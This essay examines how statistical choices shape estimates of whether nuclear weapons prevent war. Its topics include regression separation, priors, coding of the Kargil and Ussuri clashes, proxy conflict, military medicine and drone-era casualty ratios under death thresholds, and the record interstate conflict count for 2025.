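Bell and Miller reported that earlier work implied nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars than other pairs. In a 2013 article about their replication, they attributed an overestimate of "several million" to a computational error. The 2.7 million figure is implausible. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, which makes 36 pairs. If those pairs fought 2.7 million times less often than other pairs in Rauchhaus's data, one war would break out among them about every 550 million years.

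The data behind this estimate fit in a small table, which the political scientist Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, published:

| Pair-years | With war | Without war | Rate of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states nuclear-armed | 0 | 805 | 0% |
| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 | 0.014% |

The "other pairs" include pairs in which only one state has nuclear weapons. Each of the 62 wars is a pair of states at war.

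When a dataset records no wars between nuclear-armed states, a logistic regression, the usual model for events that either happen or do not, cannot give a finite estimate of the effect of nuclear weapons. The model expresses that effect as a coefficient, and raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the coefficient gives the factor by which the odds of war change. A coefficient of −1 cuts the odds to 37 per cent of their original level, and −5 cuts them to less than 1 per cent. To match a rate of exactly zero, the coefficient would have to be minus infinity. Statisticians call this problem separation, because one variable separates off a group of cases with no wars.

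Software estimates the coefficient in steps. Here, each step towards minus infinity fits the data slightly better than the last, and the program stops when the improvement becomes too small to register. A 2.7-million-fold reduction corresponds to a coefficient of about −14.8. The size of that reduction depends on where the program stopped, and a stricter stopping rule would produce a larger one. It adds nothing to what the count of zero wars already shows about how well deterrence works.

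### How much zero wars can show

At the rate for other pairs, 805 pair-years would produce 0.11 wars on average. If nuclear weapons had no effect, the chance of seeing no war between nuclear-armed states would therefore be about 90 per cent.

Pairs of nuclear-armed states fought no wars in 805 pair-years, so the conventional 95 per cent upper limit for their true rate of war is about 0.37 per cent a year, which is 27 times the rate for other pairs. The table alone therefore cannot rule out any effect between complete prevention of war and a 27-fold increase.

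Statistical power is close to zero as a result. Even if nuclear weapons prevent all wars between their owners, researchers would need to observe about 22,000 peaceful pair-years to show this at the 5 per cent level, and today's 36 pairs would take nearly 600 more years to accumulate that many. Bell and Miller's finding that nuclear pairs are not significantly less likely to fight is therefore nearly the only result that a comparison with all other pairs could have given. It refutes the claim of a 2.7-million-fold reduction, but it is not evidence that deterrence fails.

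Bell and Miller make a better argument, which does not depend on statistical significance. Nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight each other, since conventional war between great powers is very destructive and most nuclear-armed states are far apart. Even a reliable difference in the rate of war would therefore not show that nuclear weapons caused the difference.

### Adding half a war

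Political scientists usually deal with separation by Firth's method, which keeps the coefficient finite by adding a little information from outside the data. For the two-by-two table above, this amounts to adding 0.5 to each cell. Nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 pair-years, a rate of 0.062 per cent, while the rate for other pairs barely changes. Nuclear pairs now appear about four and a half times as likely to fight as other pairs, even though the data contain no war between nuclear-armed states. Beiser-McGrath gives the figure as six times because he rounded both rates before dividing. Adding half a war has this effect because nuclear pairs would be expected to fight only 0.11 wars at the rate for other pairs.

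Firth's method is equivalent to choosing a prior, which is an assumption about which effects are plausible, made before looking at the data. For very rare events, this prior gives more weight to large increases in risk than to equally large decreases. Beiser-McGrath recommends the Cauchy prior instead, which is centred on no effect and gives equal weight to increases and decreases of the same size, so the estimate is always in the same direction as the effect in the data.

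With a Cauchy prior, the data in the table above make a reduction in risk of about a quarter the most likely effect. The probability that nuclear pairs fight less often than other pairs rises from 50 per cent before the data to roughly 73 per cent after. The gain in confidence is modest, and the estimated reduction is much more believable than one by a factor of millions.

Carlisle Rainey had earlier advised researchers to check how much their results change with the prior. Beiser-McGrath repeats his warning that every default method builds in assumptions that may not suit the question. A reader who believes in deterrence could defend a prior that favours large reductions in war, and a sceptic could defend one concentrated near zero. Both would hold almost the same views after seeing the data, because 805 peaceful pair-years are too few to bring them into agreement.

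### The Kargil War

The claim that nuclear-armed states have fought zero wars with each other is open to dispute. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan secretly placed troops in mountain outposts near Kargil, in the Indian-held part of Kashmir. India fought for weeks to recover the positions, and the Pakistani forces withdrew by late July.

COW lists Kargil as an interstate war, but the death toll is so uncertain that the conflict may have fallen short of COW's threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. EBSCO's *Kargil War* gives about 527 Indian military deaths and between 400 and 4,000 Pakistani ones. With 527 Indian dead, the total reaches 1,000 only if at least 473 Pakistanis died. Pakistan's official list has 453 names, which brings the total to 980. Pervez Musharraf, who commanded the army at the time, later gave a figure of 357, which brings it to 884.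 An American estimate of about 700 Pakistani deaths gives a total of about 1,227, and the 4,000 claimed by Nawaz Sharif, then prime minister, gives about 4,527.

Whether a conflict counts as an interstate war also depends on whether the dead were soldiers or militants. According to EBSCO, Pakistan at first described its soldiers at Kargil as local militants. A coder who accepted this would have found a state on only one side and left Kargil off the list of interstate wars, however many people died.

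Rauchhaus's data record no war between India and Pakistan in 1999. This probably reflects the date of his source more than any judgement about the fighting. When he published in 2009, COW's list of interstate wars ended in 1997, and the edition that added Kargil appeared in 2010.

Counting Kargil as a war puts one war in the 805 pair-years for nuclear pairs. Their rate rises from zero to 0.12 per cent, about nine times the rate for other pairs. With the same Cauchy prior, the probability that nuclear pairs fight wars less often than other pairs falls from 73 to 13 per cent.

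| Wars between nuclear-armed states | Rate relative to other pairs | Chance of at least this many if nuclear weapons make no difference | Probability that nuclear pairs fight less (Cauchy prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 73% |
| Kargil | 9 times | 10% | 13% |
| Kargil and one other | 18 times | 0.6% | 1% |

A difference of about 20 deaths, between 980 and 1,000, therefore determines whether the best estimate is that nuclear weapons make war rarer or much more common. Conclusions about deterrence should not depend on so small a difference, and the ninefold estimate is no more reliable than the estimate of zero. One more war would make the result look statistically decisive.

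### Whether Kargil counts for or against deterrence

Kargil is also hard to interpret. Indian forces had crossed into Pakistani territory in 1965 and 1971. In 1999, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Conditional restraint*, India's cabinet ordered them to stay on their side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The order held even while the first Indian attacks were failing and the army was preparing an offensive elsewhere. If Pakistan's nuclear weapons caused this restraint, they kept a war of 1,000 deaths from becoming a much larger one. Kargil would still appear in the count as a failure of deterrence, because the count distinguishes only war from no war.

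Scholars disagree about why India showed restraint. Paul Kapur cites V. P. Malik, the Indian army chief, who said political leaders wanted international support for their case. Sumit Ganguly replies that a government facing an election and an angry public would not have given way to world opinion, so the nuclear danger must have held it back. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence is not enough to show which account is right. The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists denies that Kargil is a case of nuclear deterrence.

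There is a similar dispute about whether nuclear weapons led Pakistan to start the fighting. Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang argue that the weapons made Pakistan pursue its existing aims more vigorously, if only for a time. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks, disputes their reading of Kargil, even though Pakistan fought that war only a year after its nuclear tests.

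Robert Powell's formal model of nuclear crises treats Kargil as a low-level conflict, although it reached the usual threshold for war of 1,000 deaths. In his model, a challenger that uses more conventional force is more likely to win the fight but also more likely to set off a nuclear war. The fear of escalation keeps a strong defender, here India, from using its full strength, so a weaker state that cares more about the issue can start a limited fight it would otherwise have avoided. On this account Kargil is what the stability-instability paradox predicts, but in a dataset that uses the 1,000-death threshold it counts against the claim that nuclear pairs avoid war. The rivalry has continued in the same way, and the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026) lists militarized crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025.

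### Soviet and Chinese troops in 1969

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, on their border. China had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, so both sides were nuclear-armed. Neither government gave a full account of its losses, and estimates vary widely, but most put the dead well below 1,000. COW therefore classifies the fighting as a militarized dispute rather than a war.

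In both Kargil and the Ussuri clashes, two nuclear-armed neighbours fought over a small piece of disputed land and kept the fighting there. Kargil passes the threshold by a few hundred deaths at most on the middle estimates, and the Ussuri clashes fall short. Under UCDP's 25-death rule, both would probably count as armed conflicts. If a researcher counted both as wars, nuclear pairs would have two wars where 0.11 were expected, and the third row of the table above would apply.

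Lowering the threshold for these two cases alone would bias the comparison. Other pairs of states also had many clashes that killed fewer than 1,000 people, so a lower threshold would raise their rate too. The correct test applies one threshold to every pair. Even then, the bias disappears only if coders search for small clashes between obscure states as carefully as for clashes between nuclear powers, which is unlikely given the doubts about coverage in the dispute data.

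The Soviet-Chinese record before and after 1964 is no clearer. Bailo and Goldsmith found little conflict between the two countries from 1949, when the Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons, to 1964, and substantially more afterwards, as the paradox predicts. But after about two decades the tension subsided to a level close to that before 1949. The alliance had collapsed by the early 1960s, which would have raised the risk of conflict with or without a Chinese bomb.

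### When a state becomes nuclear-armed

All these counts also depend on the year each state is first treated as nuclear-armed, and the possible dates can be decades apart. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Bailo and Goldsmith, following earlier studies that include Rauchhaus's, count India as nuclear-armed from 1988 and Pakistan from 1990, when each is thought to have been able to build a usable weapon.

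Under either rule, India and Pakistan were already nuclear-armed when they fought the Kargil War, because it came after the 1998 tests. But counting both countries as nuclear only from 1998 would remove about 120 of the 805 nuclear pair-years. The war rate for nuclear pairs, counting Kargil, would then rise from nine times that of other pairs to about eleven times.

The choice of year matters much more for a comparison of India and Pakistan before and after they became a nuclear pair. An insurgency in Indian-held Kashmir, with Pakistani support, began in the late 1980s, and the level of conflict was high throughout the 1990s. If the pair counts as nuclear from 1990, most of the violence comes afterwards and looks like an effect of the weapons. If it counts as nuclear from 1998, most of the violence comes before, which suggests that the weapons changed little.

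Whether the Korean War counts as a war between nuclear-armed states can depend on the date from which the Soviet Union is considered one. The Interstate War Data list the Soviet Union as a participant, so a researcher who used them and dated Soviet possession from the first test in 1949 would have to record a war between two nuclear-armed states, the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1950. A rule that required an arsenal able to deter the United States would exclude it, because the Soviet Union had only a few weapons at the time.

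North Korea has at least four candidate dates for when it became a nuclear-armed state. The American secretary of state said in 2002 that it had had a couple of weapons for years. North Korea declared itself a nuclear state in 2005 and carried out a small test in 2006. A test in 2013 was more convincing evidence that it could put a warhead on a missile. Bailo and Goldsmith chose 2006 and tested other dates for their cases.

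### The pairs in the comparison group

The calculations so far compare nuclear pairs with all other pairs of states, including the many that could never have fought. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010, 99.5 per cent of pair-years have no militarized dispute.

Including so many peaceful pairs in the two-by-two table lowers the war rate with which nuclear pairs are compared. Suppose that nine in ten of the other pairs had no realistic chance of fighting, and that a researcher removed them but kept all 62 wars. The rate for the remaining pairs would be ten times as high, and at that rate nuclear pairs would be expected to have 1.1 wars. Counting Kargil as their only war would put them close to that number, and the chance of their having no wars would be 33 per cent. Neither count would suggest that nuclear weapons had any effect.

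But the same filter should apply to nuclear pairs. Of the 44 that Bailo and Goldsmith list, 25 had no conflict at all, including Britain and France, which are allies, and Britain and Israel. On their conflict scale, which runs from 0 to 6, nuclear pairs average 0.25, pairs with one nuclear state 0.04 and pairs with none 0.01. India and Pakistan average 3.54. They account for 2 per cent of the nuclear pair-years but over a quarter of the conflict, so any average for nuclear pairs largely reflects the conflict over Kashmir.

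*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) compares nuclear-armed pairs only with one another. It finds that when the nuclear balance between two states moves from unstable to stable, the probability of a militarized dispute between them rises by 950 per cent. This is the strongest statistical support for the stability-instability paradox. However, the finding covers disputes of any size, not only wars, and whether a nuclear balance is stable is a judgement that other researchers could make differently.

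Bell and Miller, by contrast, found that nuclear pairs were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict than other pairs. They explain that any apparent increase disappears once the analysis accounts for how often the two states fought before they had nuclear weapons. This adjustment removes much of the influence of India and Pakistan, which had already fought three wars by then.

### Building a non-nuclear India and Pakistan

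Bailo and Goldsmith tried to solve the comparison problem with synthetic control, a method that economists use when no single case is a good match for the one they are studying. It works in three steps for each nuclear pair:

1. Choose a group of other pairs, none with nuclear weapons on both sides, that had a similar amount of conflict before the pair in question went nuclear.
2. Find the weighted mixture of those pairs that best reproduces the real pair's record in that earlier period, using 21 predictors such as distance, military strength, trade and alliances.
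3. Follow the mixture into later years as an estimate of what would have happened without nuclear weapons on both sides.

For India and Pakistan, the mixture was 57 per cent Egypt and Israel, 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, and 11 per cent Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile and Argentina. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan rose clearly while the level in the mixture hardly changed, which fits the paradox. For China and India, treated as a nuclear pair from 1988, actual conflict stayed close to the level in the mixture. For North Korea and the United States, conflict after 2006 was lower than in the mixture.

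They conclude that there is little support for the paradox as a general rule. That seems right, but each of the three cases has a weakness. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, so a mixture that is more than half Egypt and Israel was probably calmer in the 1990s than India and Pakistan would have been even without nuclear weapons. For China and India, the nuclear date coincides with Rajiv Gandhi's 1988 visit to Beijing, which largely settled a border dispute that flared up in 1984 and could have hidden an effect of the weapons. For North Korea, the data cover only four years after the nuclear date.

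The measure of conflict also affects the result for India and Pakistan. It combines the hostility of disputes with the number of deaths and averages the combined score over five years. The wars of 1965 and 1971 killed more soldiers than Kargil but score lower, because every death toll above 1,000 falls into the same category and because the years before those wars were quieter. The rise in the score after 1990 therefore shows steadier fighting but does not show that wars became more frequent or larger.

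### When only one state has nuclear weapons

Rauchhaus found more disputes and more wars between nuclear-armed states and states without nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller also found more disputes, but not more wars. They think a state with nuclear weapons widens its interests and comes into conflict with countries it had not fought before. They found little sign that it uses the weapons as a shield for attacks on stronger opponents. On this basis, they predicted that a nuclear-armed Iran would be more likely to quarrel with new opponents than to step up its conflicts with Israel, Iraq or Saudi Arabia.

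Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and disagreed. He argues that the result depends on using every pair of states in the world and pooling them, which treats the difference between the United States and Fiji like a change within one pair over time. The emboldening effect is not robust to methods that allow for lasting differences between pairs. He found a deterrent effect instead, with nuclear-armed states less likely to be the target of militarized disputes. His summary for general readers, *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, adds that nuclear-armed states start no more disputes than others. He suggests that a threat to use nuclear weapons is more believable when a country is defending its own territory than when it is trying to take someone else's.

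Suh's result is probably the best evidence for deterrence in these studies, because it relies on disputes, which are common enough to measure. It does not show that nuclear weapons prevent wars, and it is subject to the errors in the dispute data. If coders wrongly record a state as the initiator of a clash, the error counts as evidence for emboldenment when that state has nuclear weapons and against it when its opponent does.

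In *Tempting Fate* (2019), Avey uses COW data to count 16 wars between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and 19 between states without nuclear weapons. He concludes that the two kinds of war occur about equally often. The raw counts are similar, but far fewer pairs of states have exactly one nuclear-armed member. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, which start in 1954, such pairs account for about 51,000 pair-years, compared with 514,000 for pairs without nuclear weapons. Wars with one nuclear-armed side were therefore roughly eight times as common per pair-year.

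This does not show that the weapons caused the wars. The United States took part in several of the 16, and it could have fought distant countries without nuclear weapons. Avey argues that a weak state can fight a nuclear-armed one because it poses too small a danger to provoke a nuclear strike. He expects such wars mainly where the nuclear-armed side is much stronger in conventional forces.

The number 16 also depends on counting rules. In an appendix, *Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly*, Avey says he counted only the first year of each war and left out most of the non-nuclear members of American-led coalitions. If he had included them, Britain against North Korea in 1950 would count as a war between two states without nuclear weapons, although Britain was fighting alongside a nuclear power. When he switched to the Interstate War Data, the Korean War was no longer on his list of wars in which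 only one side had nuclear weapons, because that dataset lists the Soviet Union on the other side. His main findings about the balance of power held after these changes.

### Fighting through others

All these counts leave out indirect conflict, in which states act against each other without fighting directly. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that this omission is why earlier studies have disagreed. They added an indicator of indirect conflict to existing data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in it. *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast with both researchers, lists the main forms as proxy warfare, training and equipping foreign forces, covert action and cyber operations.

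Standard counts of wars between nuclear-armed states leave out conflicts like the Soviet war in Afghanistan in the 1980s, in which the United States armed the Afghan insurgents but the two superpowers did not fight each other. COW and UCDP include the war because a state fought an armed group, but neither records a war between the Soviet Union and the United States. The two-by-two table therefore counts the decade as ten peaceful pair-years.

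If nuclear weapons lead rival states to compete in other countries instead of fighting each other, the number of wars between nuclear-armed states could fall while the number of wars in the world stayed the same or grew. Atwell and Logan's finding is consistent with this but does not show that the weapons are responsible. Most nuclear-armed states are also rich or powerful, and such states have more means and more reasons than others to support foreign armies. The United States and the Soviet Union would probably have backed opposite sides in many civil wars even if neither had built nuclear weapons.

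## Military medicine and wars that fall below a death threshold

Military medicine can lower the number of recorded wars even if governments make the same decisions about war, because most datasets include a conflict only once enough people have died in it. Nuclear weapons, if they prevent wars, do so by changing those decisions. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argued in *Dead Wrong?* (2014) that improved medicine explains part of the apparent decline of war. More soldiers now survive their wounds, so wars have become less deadly without necessarily becoming less frequent.

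Fazal's summary for the Global Observatory, *Is War in Decline?* (2014), describes four changes that help soldiers survive. Soldiers go into battle healthier because of vaccination, better childhood nutrition and field sanitation. Antibiotics, anaesthetics and the return of the tourniquet save more of the wounded. Helicopters can bring a casualty to hospital within an hour, which is NATO's target. Helmets and body armour protect the head and trunk, where wounds are most often fatal.

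### Wounded soldiers for each death

Fazal's main evidence is the ratio of soldiers wounded to soldiers killed. In *Military Medicine and the Changing Costs of War*, she puts this ratio at 3:1 for centuries, rising slowly in the nineteenth and twentieth. For American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan it more than tripled, to between 10:1 and 17:1. Mogensen cites a longer series from *Dead Wrong?* in which the ratio rises from less than 2:1 in 1750 to more than 6:1 today.

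The ratio of wounded to killed was below 2 in 1750, so the historical figure of 3:1 is best read as a rough average. The First World War had about 20 million wounded and 10 million military dead, a ratio of 2:1, according to the Kyiv Independent's *A grim record?*. Coupland and Meddings (1999), in *Mortality associated with use of weapons in armed conflicts*, reviewed fighting between 1929 and 1996 and found at least twice as many wounded as killed, and sometimes 13 times as many. They attribute the variation partly to the weapons used, so medical care does not always explain a change in the ratio.

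The American ratios of wounded to dead are slightly lower than Fazal's. The military historian Richard Gabriel gives 3,480 deaths by hostile fire and 31,931 wounded in Iraq, and 1,227 dead and 11,411 wounded in ten years of war in Afghanistan. Both ratios are a little over 9:1. The wounded include soldiers who returned to duty within three days. An army that counted only the wounded who needed a hospital bed would report a lower ratio for the same fighting, so comparisons with older wars are uncertain.

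Hospital treatment can explain only a small part of the rise since 1945. The share of American wounded who died after reaching medical care fell from 4.5 per cent in the Second World War to 2.5 per cent in Korea, according to Small Wars Journal's *Casualty Aversion, The Challenge in Medical Planning for LSCO*. That decline saves 60 lives among 3,000 wounded who reach care. Most of the gain must come from armour, first aid and quick evacuation, before hospital treatment begins.

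### The same fighting with fewer dead

If r soldiers are wounded for each one killed, a war with C casualties has C/(r + 1) deaths. At three wounded per death, a war with 4,000 casualties has 1,000 deaths and meets COW's threshold. At ten wounded per death, the same casualties include about 364 deaths, too few for COW or for Project Mars, which requires at least 500. UCDP would still record the war, but as a minor conflict.

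| Army and period | Wounded per death | Deaths among 4,000 casualties | Casualties needed for 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All armies, First World War | 2 | 1,333 | 3,000 |
| Historical average (Fazal) | 3 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| American forces, Battle of Hue, 1968 (Small Wars Journal) | 5 | 667 | 6,000 |
| American forces, Iraq (Gabriel) | 9.2 | 393 | 10,200 |
| American forces, recent wars, lower figure (Fazal) | 10 | 364 | 11,000 |
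| American forces, recent wars, upper figure (Fazal) | 17 | 222 | 18,000 |

Wars with tens of thousands of dead stay on every list whatever the ratio of wounded to killed. Better medical care can affect whether small wars and borderline cases such as Kargil are counted.

Sanitation may have removed more wars from COW's list than surgery did, because COW includes deaths from disease. Fazal and Paul Poast (2019), in *War Is Not Over*, cite a six-week campaign in the Spanish-American War of 1898 with 293 casualties from fighting and 3,681 from illness. In the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, disease caused nearly 80 per cent of the deaths. At that share, a war with only about 200 combat deaths would reach the 1,000-death threshold. With modern hygiene, a war with the same number of combat deaths would fall far below it.

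Spagat and colleagues use the same history to argue for a bias in the opposite direction. More American soldiers died of infectious disease than of enemy action in every war before the Second World War, so a count limited to battle deaths makes earlier wars look less deadly than they were. Both biases can exist at once, because better hygiene exaggerates the fall in the number of wars on COW's list, while leaving out disease understates the fall in deaths.

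### How much of the decline medicine explains

In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Nonfatal Casualties and the Changing Costs of War*, Fazal reports that battle deaths suggest a 50 per cent decline in armed conflict since 1946. When she adds estimates of the wounded, the decline shrinks to less than 20 per cent, which she thinks is probably too small to establish a trend. Mogensen quotes her as conceding in *Dead Wrong?* that casualties still fell.

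Spagat and colleagues accept that the effect is real, at least for rich countries. They reply that saving soldiers' lives is one reason battle deaths fell, and so is part of the decline of war rather than an objection to it. They also leave medicine out of their explanation of why war changed around 1950, because it improved too gradually to cause a sharp break.

Spagat and colleagues are right if the question is whether war kills fewer people, since a soldier's survival is a real gain, but Fazal is right if the question is whether governments and armed groups fight less often. Fazal's objection still applies to Spagat and colleagues' main result, which concerns how often wars began. Project Mars also has a death threshold, so better medicine could reduce the number of wars it lists.

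Fazal's figures allow a rough estimate of how many wars better medicine could move below a death threshold. If deaths fell by 50 per cent and casualties by 20 per cent, the number of casualties per death rose by a factor of 1.6. That would raise a ratio of 3 wounded per death to about 5.4, well short of the American ratio. Half the wars in Project Mars lie between its minimum of 500 deaths and its median of 4,178. If death tolls between those two points follow a power law, dividing every toll by 1.6 would push about 14 per cent of wars below the minimum.

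The number of wars expected between 1951 and 2011 would then fall from 82 to about 70. The chance of 49 or fewer would be about 0.5 per cent, so there would still be evidence of a slowdown, and medicine would account for about 12 of the 33 wars separating the expected and observed numbers. If every army in the world had moved from three wounded per death to ten, the expected number would fall to 59 and the chance of 49 or fewer would rise to about 11 per cent. Medicine could therefore explain away the slowdown only if soldiers everywhere received something close to American care.

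The comparison with 1900 to 1950 is more sensitive to the correction for medicine. The milder correction lowers the expected number of wars from 63 to 54, and the chance of 49 or fewer is then about 27 per cent. This removes most of the evidence that wars became less frequent than they were in that period.

### Armies without helicopters

Most recent wars are civil wars in poor countries, and Fazal (2014), in *The Reports of War's Demise Have Been Somewhat Exaggerated*, acknowledges that these countries benefit much less from medical advances. Fazal and Poast respond that civil wars usually involve a state army, which invests in medicine, and that the Red Cross and other aid groups treat rebels as well as soldiers. Britain also sent body armour to the Free Syrian Army, a rebel group.

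That shows some of the benefit reaches poor countries, but not how much. Media reports from Syria suggested nearly one wounded for each death, which would be a lower ratio than in the First World War. Fazal and Poast think journalists and aid workers missed many of the wounded. They are probably right, which would mean reliable ratios are scarcest for the kind of war that has been most common since 1945.

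The effect is also small when only one side has good medicine. Suppose a rich army with ten wounded per death fights a poor army with three, and the war causes 4,000 casualties. If the armies share the casualties equally, about 682 soldiers die, compared with 1,000 if both had three wounded per death, and the war drops off COW's list. If the poor army suffers 3,600 of the casualties, as the weaker side in such a war often does, about 936 die. That is only 64 fewer than 1,000, although the rich army's own deaths fall from 100 to 36.

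COW's coding rules may cancel the effect where records are poorest. When a source gives only total casualties, COW's coders assume three wounded for every death, and they would apply that ratio to a modern war regardless of the medical care the soldiers received.

Fazal and Poast extend the argument to UCDP, whose threshold is only 25 deaths. A conflict with 270 casualties in a year would have about 68 deaths at the old ratio of three wounded per death but fewer than 25 at ten wounded per death, so UCDP would not count it. The number of conflicts in UCDP's data has risen anyway, and correcting for medicine would make that rise steeper.

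### Evacuation under drones in Ukraine

Many of the gains from military medicine depend on moving the wounded quickly. The United States could fly casualties out of Iraq and Afghanistan because it controlled the air. Fazal and Poast warned that these gains could be lost in a war against a more equal opponent, and they expected more of the wounded to die.

In Ukraine, small drones have made evacuating the wounded dangerous for both armies. Evacuations that once took hours can now take three days, according to Euromaidan Press (2026), citing Reuters. Medics interviewed for the Kyiv Independent's *In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive* described waits that could last a month or more and said vehicles could get no closer than 10 to 20 kilometres to the most forward positions. One medic estimated that 80 per cent of the soldiers whom timely evacuation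 might have saved died at the front. Ground robots carry some of the wounded, but a deputy battalion commander said they fail to reach the positions four times out of five.

The German broadcaster DW reports that doctors advise soldiers by video and send medicine by drone, which can keep a soldier with an amputation alive for weeks. It also reports that fewer wounded soldiers now reach doctors, because drones can attack a zone up to 25 kilometres wide.

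Ukrainian estimates of Russian losses show the ratio of wounded to killed falling far below its historical level. *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026), by the Ukrainian defence ministry's news agency ArmyInform, puts Russian losses at three wounded for every one killed until spring 2024. By late 2025, the dead made up 56 per cent of casualties, or about 0.8 wounded per death. President Zelensky put the share at 62 per cent in March 2026. Paul Heslop, a United Nations mine-action adviser in Ukraine, told UN News in *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine's battlefield* (2026) that about three in four casualties now die, compared with one in four normally.

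These figures conflict with the best-known outside estimate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put Russian casualties through December 2025 at nearly 1.2 million, including 275,000 to 325,000 killed. That is about 2.7 to 3.4 wounded or missing for each death, close to the old average. (The Kyiv Independent gives 3.7 to 4.3 because it divides all casualties, including the dead, by deaths.) A source in Zelensky's office told the newspaper that the dead made up roughly 35 per cent of Russian losses until 2025 and a larger share afterwards. If total casualties were 1.2 million, at least 420,000 would have been killed. Either the think tank's estimate of deaths is too low or the Ukrainian share is too high.

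Ukraine also has an interest in reporting many Russian deaths and few of its own. Euromaidan Press gives Ukraine's ratio as about five wounded per death. Fortune (2026) cites the think tank's upper estimates of 600,000 Ukrainian casualties and 140,000 killed, which imply about 3.3 wounded per death. The medics' accounts make a ratio of five hard to believe.

The direction of the change is more credible than its size, because medics on the Ukrainian side describe the same problem in their own army. But difficulty evacuating the wounded is only one cause. Many drones carry enough explosive to kill a soldier outright, and Russian commanders keep ordering assaults across open ground and often leave their wounded behind. A future war with as many drones but different tactics might have a less extreme ratio.

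### What a fixed threshold compares

A study that uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths to compare wars before and after some date assumes that 1,000 deaths represent the same amount of fighting in both periods. But 1,000 deaths correspond to about 4,000 casualties at the historical ratio of wounded to killed, 11,000 at the recent American ratio and 1,800 at the ratio ArmyInform reports for Russia in late 2025. If a weapon spread while medicine was improving, some small wars would fall below the threshold because more of the wounded survived, and the resulting fall in recorded wars would appear to be the weapon's effect.

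Comparing states in the same years does not fully solve the problem. Several nuclear-armed states can afford good medical care, so a clash between two of them may kill fewer soldiers than an equally large clash between poorer states, and so be less likely to count as a war. This would make nuclear deterrence look slightly more effective than it is.

The most direct correction would be a threshold based on the total killed and wounded, but most wars lack reliable counts of the wounded, and body armour would still distort the total by preventing some wounds. A researcher can more easily repeat the analysis with several death thresholds, as Spagat and colleagues did. For a war between two armies with American standards of care, a threshold of 364 deaths today corresponds to 1,000 at the old ratio of wounded to killed. If a decline appears at 1,000 but disappears when the later threshold drops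 to 364, it could be due entirely to better medical care.

Drones could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A border conflict with 2,000 casualties would have killed about 500 soldiers at the historical ratio. If 56 per cent of casualties died, it would kill about 1,120. A researcher using COW's threshold would then record a new war after the drones arrived, although the two armies had fought no more than before.

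## The record number of interstate conflicts in 2025

UCDP's low threshold means its yearly count includes clashes that COW would exclude. In June 2026, UCDP reported 65 state-based conflicts for 2025, the most since its series began in 1946. Thirteen were wars, the most since 1992. Interstate conflicts rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, which Uppsala University also describes as a record. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) presented the figures alongside Pinker's argument that wars have become rarer.

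Bartlett (2026) lists the eight interstate conflicts in *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR. Russia fought Ukraine, India fought Pakistan, Pakistan fought Afghanistan, and Thailand fought Cambodia. Israel fought Iran, Syria and Yemen. The United States and Britain fought Yemen's Houthi movement in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden.

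### One very large war and seven smaller conflicts

UCDP attributes 94,700 deaths in 2025 to the war between Russia and Ukraine, about 62 per cent of all battle-related deaths in the world. Bartlett gives 77,700 deaths on the Russian side and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side. The conflict would count as a war under any dataset's rules.

Iran and Israel fought for twelve days in June 2025. Uppsala University also calls this a war, and Escola de Cultura de Pau, a peace research centre in Barcelona, puts the dead at more than a thousand, many of them civilians. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group that monitors Iran, counted about 1,190 dead there: 435 military personnel, 436 civilians and 319 people it could not classify. Even if all 319 were soldiers, Iran's military dead would total about 750, and nearly all of the roughly 30 Israeli dead were civilians. The conflict therefore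 passes UCDP's threshold for a war but probably not COW's. Israel would also have trouble qualifying as a participant under COW's rules, because it lost far fewer than 100 combatants and so would need to have had 1,000 personnel in active combat.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 lasted four days. The two governments acknowledged losing about 20 soldiers and 60 civilians between them, though each claimed to have killed many more of the other side's forces. On the acknowledged figures, a rule that counted only soldiers' deaths would leave the clash below even UCDP's threshold of 25. Whether a dataset includes this fighting between two nuclear-armed states could therefore depend on whether the people killed were soldiers or civilians.

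At least 123 Cambodian and 33 Thai soldiers died in the two countries' border fighting, according to *Conflict Barometer 2025* (2026), the yearly survey of the Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research (HIIK). Pakistan and Afghanistan each claimed to have killed dozens or hundreds of the other's fighters in October, but their claims total well under 1,000 deaths.

Israel's conflict with Syria is the least clear of the eight. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, Israel moved troops into southern Syria, and in July 2025 it bombed the defence ministry in Damascus and Syrian government forces fighting around the city of Suwayda. UCDP treats this as a conflict between two states. A coder could instead have treated Israel as a foreign power intervening in the fighting among Syrians around Suwayda. UCDP calls this an internationalized intrastate conflict, and under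 that category the strikes would not have added to the interstate count.

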